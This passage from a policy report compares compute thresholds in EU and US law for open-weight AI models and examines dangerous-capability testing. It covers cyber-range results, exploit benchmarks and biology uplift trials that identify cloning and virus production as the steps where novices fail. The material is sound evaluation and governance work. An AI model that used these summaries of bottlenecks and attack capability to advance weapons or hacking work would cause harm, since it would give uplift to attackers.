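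| 16× | MIRI, low end | 4,096 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 216,000 | 7.1 × 10²⁹ |

At a rate of 3× a year, the model falls below 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the rescinded 2023 US executive order, but at 6× it is above it. It crosses the threshold at about 3.1×, so an error of a few percent in Ho and colleagues' estimate would be enough to reverse the result. Their estimate also dates from 2024, so using it up to 2026 assumes that the rate has stayed the same.

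If the effective compute from each FLOP grows 6× a year, a model trained in 2026 would have to use less than about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023 terms. One of the European Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If someone trained that model in 2026, the threshold would cover it, along with almost every other serious language model.

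To get better data on g, researchers would have to train models with old and new methods at several scales and compare them, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive at the frontier. They suggest that regulators pay for some of these experiments. They also say that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a smooth yearly rate can be badly wrong for any particular year.

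A value of g measured on text prediction could be wrong for virology or hacking. Pretraining compute is closely linked to how well a model predicts the next token, but Erben and colleagues report that it is only weakly linked to average benchmark scores and is an unreliable guide to any single task. Researchers must also decide whether to include gains from post-training, which Heim and Koessler put at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. Because g is an average for the whole field, it is also a poor guide to a developer well ahead of or behind the others.

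Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute would track risk better than raw compute, but they prefer raw compute for a first filter because it is much easier to measure. The estimates published since then support them. An analyst who reports effective compute should at least state the assumed g and show the result for a higher and a lower value.

### What an outsider can check

For an open-weight model, an outsider can normally work out the number of active parameters from the published architecture. This gives N in the formula, which is enough to set a rough limit on training compute. With 37 billion active parameters, V3 needed about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so its pretraining would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest token count in the European Commission's examples is 36 trillion. An outsider who knew nothing about V3's training data could therefore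 conclude that its pretraining was probably below the threshold.

The other inputs depend on what the developer discloses. The weights contain no record of the number of training tokens, the chip-hours, the utilisation, the attempts generated in reinforcement learning or the synthetic samples thrown away. DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers, and its figures are consistent. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by its 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 2.664 million chip-hours, the total it reports for pretraining. This check can expose a careless mistake, but a developer who wanted to understate a training run could publish smaller numbers that were just as consistent.

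Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could verify compute, but this mostly hasn't happened yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical check. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip-hours, but each sees only its own customers, and some developers own their machines. Nvidia's H100 chips have built-in counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

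Erben and colleagues suggest ways to find suspicious compute figures without access to the training hardware. A regulator could compare the developer's two estimates and investigate if they differ more than tenfold, or check them against the energy used in training. It could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check would flag many honest developers of small models, because a model distilled from a strong teacher performs well for its compute, and under the rules its developer does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

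## Compute thresholds in law and how well they track hazard

Once a developer has a figure for training compute, it can compare that with the thresholds in law. Of the rules below, only an abandoned US export rule would have required permission to share weights, and it exempted open weights. The others mainly require the developer to document, test or report on the model, and let the developer decide whether to publish it. All the rules count training compute, and none sets a limit on the compute used to run a model.

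| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
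| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public report on each model, incident reports; for large firms, a published safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California's | Similar to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, a US bill | 10²⁶ operations; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Reports, then audits, then licensed outside verification | In committee, September 2026 |
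| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule of 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, closed weights only | Licence to export the weights | Rescinded May 2025 |

### The EU's two thresholds

Under the lower EU threshold, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do an unusually wide range of tasks well.

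This threshold is meant to identify broad models, so a narrow model can fall outside it however dangerous it is. The 2023 US order covered one such case by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The newer state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and they have no lower threshold for biology.

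Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. It must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

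A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, which is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

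The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, using the wider criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission notes in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the developer takes on the extra duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the developer has already published the weights by then, any evaluation comes too late to affect the release.

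Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand that a developer recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### The limits of the open-source exemption

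Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about the data. These exemptions end when a model is classed as a systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety duties by publishing the weights.

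Many open-weight models don't qualify in any case. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The Commission rules out research-only licences and licences that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer can still check users' identities or add proportionate safety restrictions, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

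Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that fine-tuned V3 with 10²² FLOP would have used less than 1% of that amount. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead.

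The Commission expects a modification on this scale to change the model's risk significantly. Removing the model's refusals can also do so, with far less compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking.

### Thresholds of 10²⁶ in the United States

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Deployment includes giving a third party a model to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or plan to use,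 more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

California's legislators knew that the threshold would miss some risks. They included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all concern measurability, and they don't include how many dangerous models the definition leaves out.

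As originally enacted in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause would have covered a small, capable model that a compute threshold alone misses.

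New York then amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* both give a definition with only the 10²⁶ threshold. That definition covers a distilled model only if its own training compute is above 10²⁶. The Act also excludes companies that only host or deploy other developers' models. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

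The US export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling those would have achieved little. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied.

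### Revenue and spending

Most current American rules combine a compute threshold with a measure of the developer's size. California's additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York replaced its earlier thresholds on compute costs with the same figure.

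The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, would set three tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives them as follows:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents.
- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a safety framework, a yearly audit and an entry in a federal register.
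- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would have to assess the developer's safety measures continuously.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, a provision aimed at the laws of California and New York and at Illinois's SB 315. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

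One provision of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bill addresses open weights. It gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first hosted a model and later published its weights would then have to publish a new report by the time it released the weights. This would be useful for staged releases, where a risk assessment of the hosted version doesn't cover what people can do with the weights.

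Size thresholds in these laws apply only to developers whose models already meet the compute threshold. Under SB 53, for example, a company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Revenue is also a poor guide to the hazard of an open-weight model, because a developer that gives its models away may earn very little from them. The bill partly allows for this by setting a low revenue figure and a high spending figure, since a well-funded laboratory can spend a lot before it earns anything.

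A spending threshold can miss a strong model that was cheap to train. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research, which the bill would count, but even ten such runs a year would leave a developer far short of $1 billion over three years.

### Which open-weight models the thresholds reach

The formula for estimating training compute shows how much training text a model needs to reach each threshold. The table covers pretraining only.

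| Active parameters | Tokens for 10²³ | Tokens for 10²⁵ | Tokens for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.45 trillion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.04 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

A model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the European Commission's examples, crosses 10²³ floating-point operations with fewer than 500 million active parameters, 10²⁵ with about 46 billion and 10²⁶ with about 460 billion. The EU's lower threshold of 10²³ therefore covers almost every serious open language model, and its upper threshold of 10²⁵ covers those with unusually many active parameters. The American threshold of 10²⁶ would cover very few open models on pretraining alone, though long reinforcement learning or a lot of private synthetic data could push others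 over it.

### The dispute over the EU's upper threshold

The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023, and the Commission can change it by a delegated act, without a new law. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

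In February 2026, LexisNexis reported, based on an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was apparently unchanged when enforcement began. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), included no new threshold and no designation of a model below the existing one.

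People on both sides agree that the figure is out of date, but the right correction depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold that follows the definition has to rise as developers use more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, a threshold of 10²⁵ in 2023 would reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

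A compute threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 becomes about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026. That is about 1,700 times lower than a threshold that rises with the compute used to train the strongest models. The lower threshold matters more for decisions about open weights, since a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer because other developers have built stronger ones.

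The FRONTIER Act would require officials to set compute thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking improvements in algorithms into account, and to review the thresholds at least every two years. But officials could only raise them. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible at 10²⁵ operations, officials couldn't lower the threshold to include it.

### The arguments for and against compute

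Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure and rises with capability on average. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares small developers who couldn't afford a dangerous training run. They would not use a threshold to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), mainly because the relation between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing. Developers can improve a model in many ways that add little to its training compute. She also points out that researchers have been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators have little basis for choosing a particular figure. If they use compute anyway, she wants thresholds that are adjusted as the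 field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute alone can't determine risk. They disagree about how many dangerous models are likely to be below a threshold. Heim and Koessler's filter works if there are almost none but fails if there are many, because nobody is obliged to test the models it misses.

Combining compute with measures more closely tied to hazard, as Bommasani and colleagues advise, is one way to deal with this uncertainty. The EU comes closest to doing this, because developers can contest a classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. US Senator Mark Warner has proposed abandoning the fixed compute threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, his Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities and require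 developers to give the government access for testing, but would not make them wait for its approval before release.

### How well compute predicts

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had pretrained with about a twelfth of that compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 59.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Llama scored 51.1%. On a set of mathematics problems, V3 scored 90.2% and Llama 73.8%.

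Smaller models caught up soon afterwards. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 14B on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for the Qwen3 family, pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Keppler and colleagues found this model close to Llama 3.1 405B on questions from security certificates. The EU threshold covers Llama but does not cover the two models trained with less compute, although neither is clearly weaker. If Llama's abilities had been hazardous in July 2024, the threshold would have caught the first model to have them but missed at least two others within a year.

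A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. It attributed this to OpenAI finding it more productive to use compute on later stages of training than on a bigger pretraining run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary. Both models were probably above the EU threshold, so the threshold would not have distinguished between them.

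Training compute may also be a poor guide to how much a model knows, because its formula uses active parameters, which Li found less closely linked to factual knowledge than total parameters. The formula also includes the number of training tokens, which could make up some of the difference. A regulator worried about detailed knowledge of pathogens would still have reason to look at total parameters as well as compute.

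These cases still allow a weaker claim, that compute separates models much better when they used very different amounts of it than when they used similar amounts. The twelvefold gap between V3 and Llama is small compared with the range among open models, since one of the Commission's examples used about a five-hundredth of Llama's total. The evidence also concerns general ability, and nobody has published a count of how many models with a tested hazardous ability are below each legal threshold.

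A compute threshold used as a first filter would have had to be just under 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 to select both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 14B. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the equivalent threshold would fall to 10²⁴ in 2026 and about 3 × 10²³ in 2027, close to the EU's threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. A filter set that low would select most serious open language models, so regulators would need a closer test to identify the dangerous ones.

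## Measuring dangerous capabilities before release

A capability assessment measures hazard much more directly than a count of training operations does. But the evaluator has to choose the harm, the tasks, the test conditions and the threshold, and a mistake in any of these choices can let a dangerous model pass.

### From a harmful outcome to a threshold

The evaluator starts by naming the harmful outcome. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to always assess four kinds of risk, which Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These categories are too broad to test. An outcome such as "someone without laboratory training makes a virus from its genetic sequence" is narrow enough because it specifies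 the person, the skills and the result.

The evaluator then divides the outcome into steps and finds out where people fail without the model's help. A model adds little danger by helping with a step that most people can manage anyway. Experts can misjudge which steps are hard. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. Far more people than expected failed at molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. A test for this outcome should therefore concentrate on those two steps.

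Tests for dangerous capabilities have to measure the skills needed for each step of a harmful task. Vanschoren wants biologists to help design biology tests and security specialists to help design cyber tests, since a general reasoning test might not reveal a specific dangerous ability. A quiz on virology terms, for example, gives little idea of whether a model can work out why a cloning reaction failed.

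The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability. For a long task, evaluators need to give the model suitable tools, enough tokens to finish, several attempts and the prompts that work best. They also have to deal with refusals. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) scored a model's refusal as zero on a virology design problem. For open weights, that method would understate the hazard, because anyone can remove the refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched off the separate safety filters of closed models for the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but left every model's trained refusals in place. Leaving them in place probably made little difference to the cyber results, because GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit.

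A model's score is easier to interpret beside a human expert's. In the comparison by Zhang et al., experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Tighter limits would have lowered the experts' scores and made the models look stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. It found that in 2023 models started to complete tasks for people with less than one year of experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks typical of people with more than ten years.

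Finally, the evaluator sets a threshold, with a margin for error because users may later find abilities that the evaluators missed. One way to do this is to count a model as below the threshold only if

S + 2 × SE + E < T

A developer can treat a model as safe only if its score stays below the level at which it would give serious help, even after adding two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation) and an allowance for ability that the evaluators failed to bring out. Suppose that level is 45%, the score of a typical expert, and a model scores 35% with a standard error of 3 points. If better prompts have gained other evaluators 10 points on the same test, the adjusted score is 35 + 6 + 10 = 51%, so the developer can't treat the model as safe. An allowance of this size is plausible, since CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 in mathematics were 5% to 10% lower without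 a prompt that its developer supplied.

### Four kinds of test

Multiple-choice knowledge tests are the cheapest to run. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that a regulator treat a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Troubleshooting tests present a practical problem, such as a failed experiment, and ask for the cause or remedy. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model must pick all the correct statements from a list. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

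In an agent task, the model does the work itself. The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's newer Zero Energy network has stronger protections and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

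A trial with human participants measures how much the model helps people, and is by far the most expensive kind of test. In Hong and colleagues' trial, volunteers attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each in a fully equipped laboratory, or more than 22,000 hours in total.

| Kind of test | Cost | Closeness to real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Up to about $1,000 and three days' work | Low: shows what the model knows and can work out on paper |
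| Troubleshooting | Cheap to run, but experts have to write the questions and take the test themselves | Moderate: practical problems, but the model only chooses or writes an answer |
| Agent task in a simulated network | Months to build, then up to hundreds of dollars per attempt | High for cyber attack, except that no human defenders respond |
| Trial with human participants | Months of work by researchers and volunteers | Highest, though with safe substitutes for the dangerous material |

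Evaluators can't run resource-intensive tests on every model. Vanschoren would reserve them for models that reach a set level of general capability or that developers intend for high-risk fields. He also warns that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, so the capability threshold needs to be low.

### Scores of recent open-weight models

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The table also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, and two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. All scores are percentages.

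| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad problems in the same sciences | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 57.2 |

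The two science tests include biology, but its results aren't reported separately, so the tests are weak evidence about biological weapons. CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, but measured how readily and in how much detail it answered, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, which shows that it refused less often, but refusals matter little once the weights are public.

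The cyber tests separate GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview much better than the knowledge test does. The models are 1.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond, the knowledge test, which is within its error, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. An evaluator who used only GPQA Diamond would have judged the two models about equally capable.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on two tests. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own assessment. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

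K3's one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of its true success rate, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 45%. Even a model that failed all ten attempts could have a true rate of up to about 31%. An attacker can also try again. If K3's rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

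The security company Irregular found the same weakness over long attacks in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a multi-step attack but never finished one. The gap may have narrowed since. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news item from November 2026, the testing company Vals had an open DeepSeek model attack two simulated networks. It completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. This account is second-hand, and the models were following multi-step instructions, which may be easier than finding a way through a network unaided.

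### Test scores and real help in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a common laboratory virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

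The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling.

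Models of that generation had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the poor result needs explaining. In molecular cloning, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Novices may also have been unable to recognise bad answers or ask the right follow-up questions. Two-fifths of the participants given models never uploaded a photograph. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

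Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit with largely the same generation of models. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The tasks probably explain most of the difference between the studies, since Zhang's participants only had to give an answer on a screen, while Hong's had to produce living cells or a working virus. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so a more skilled user might get more out of them.

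Hong and colleagues' trial has several limits:

- It was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and simplified the cloning. Someone working alone would have had to obtain these and join the steps together.
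- The models date from mid-2025. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks.

The trial's most serious limitation for a release decision is the age of the models it used. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended. Anyone can therefore now download a model that is probably stronger than those the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

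The trial still affects how evaluators should interpret written tests. If written tests overstate practical help, a high score is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove the model is dangerous. A low score is more reassuring, provided the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. A developer can't run an eight-week trial before every release, but a few trials could show how much to adjust written scores.

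### A capability threshold for the EU

In a proposal written for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren express the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models as a single number.

The regulator chooses a set of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six, and their worked example uses four of them with 33 models. The regulator standardises the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. Then it applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability, and it accounted for 69% of the variation in their example. To rate a new model, the regulator multiplies its score on each benchmark, as a fraction from 0 to 1, by that benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

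The threshold is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

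The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model that scored at least 0.99 would then have high-impact capabilities.

This threshold and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP classify two open-weight models in opposite ways. Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold but scored only 0.52, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it and scored 1.83. The capability scores agree with DeepSeek's own tests, in which V3 did better than Llama.

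Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would be tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with thresholds of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would go on to the expensive tests of programming agents. The percentages are illustrative. The regulator would publish exact instructions and update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

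For open-weight decisions, updating the reference model has the same drawback as a compute threshold that rises with the strongest models. Hobbhahn and colleagues said in July 2025 that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The benchmarks also don't test for weapons or hacking capabilities, apart from programming skill that a hacker could use. The proposal is therefore better suited to finding advanced models than dangerous ones. An evaluator could adapt it by using biology or cyber tests and keeping the reference score fixed.

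CAISI combines benchmark results using a method based on item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so models don't all have to be tested on the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Scores based on few tests are less certain, and K3's score had a wide uncertainty interval because it came from ExploitBench alone.

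### What experts want thresholds to measure

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what thresholds for advanced AI should measure (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

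| Kind of threshold | Meaning in the survey | Average agreement that it should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An ability together with the safeguards it requires | 1.13 |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Training compute | The computation used in training | 0.28 |

The survey's concept of a red line suits open-weight models better than its concept of a capability threshold, because users can remove the safeguards that the threshold relies on. Private-sector experts leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other experts leaned in favour (0.52).

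The experts supported basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how harm could occur (1.05), more than on trials of how much a model helps people (0.61). They agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). Of all 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool at all, and they acknowledge that their questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are.

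### How test results go wrong

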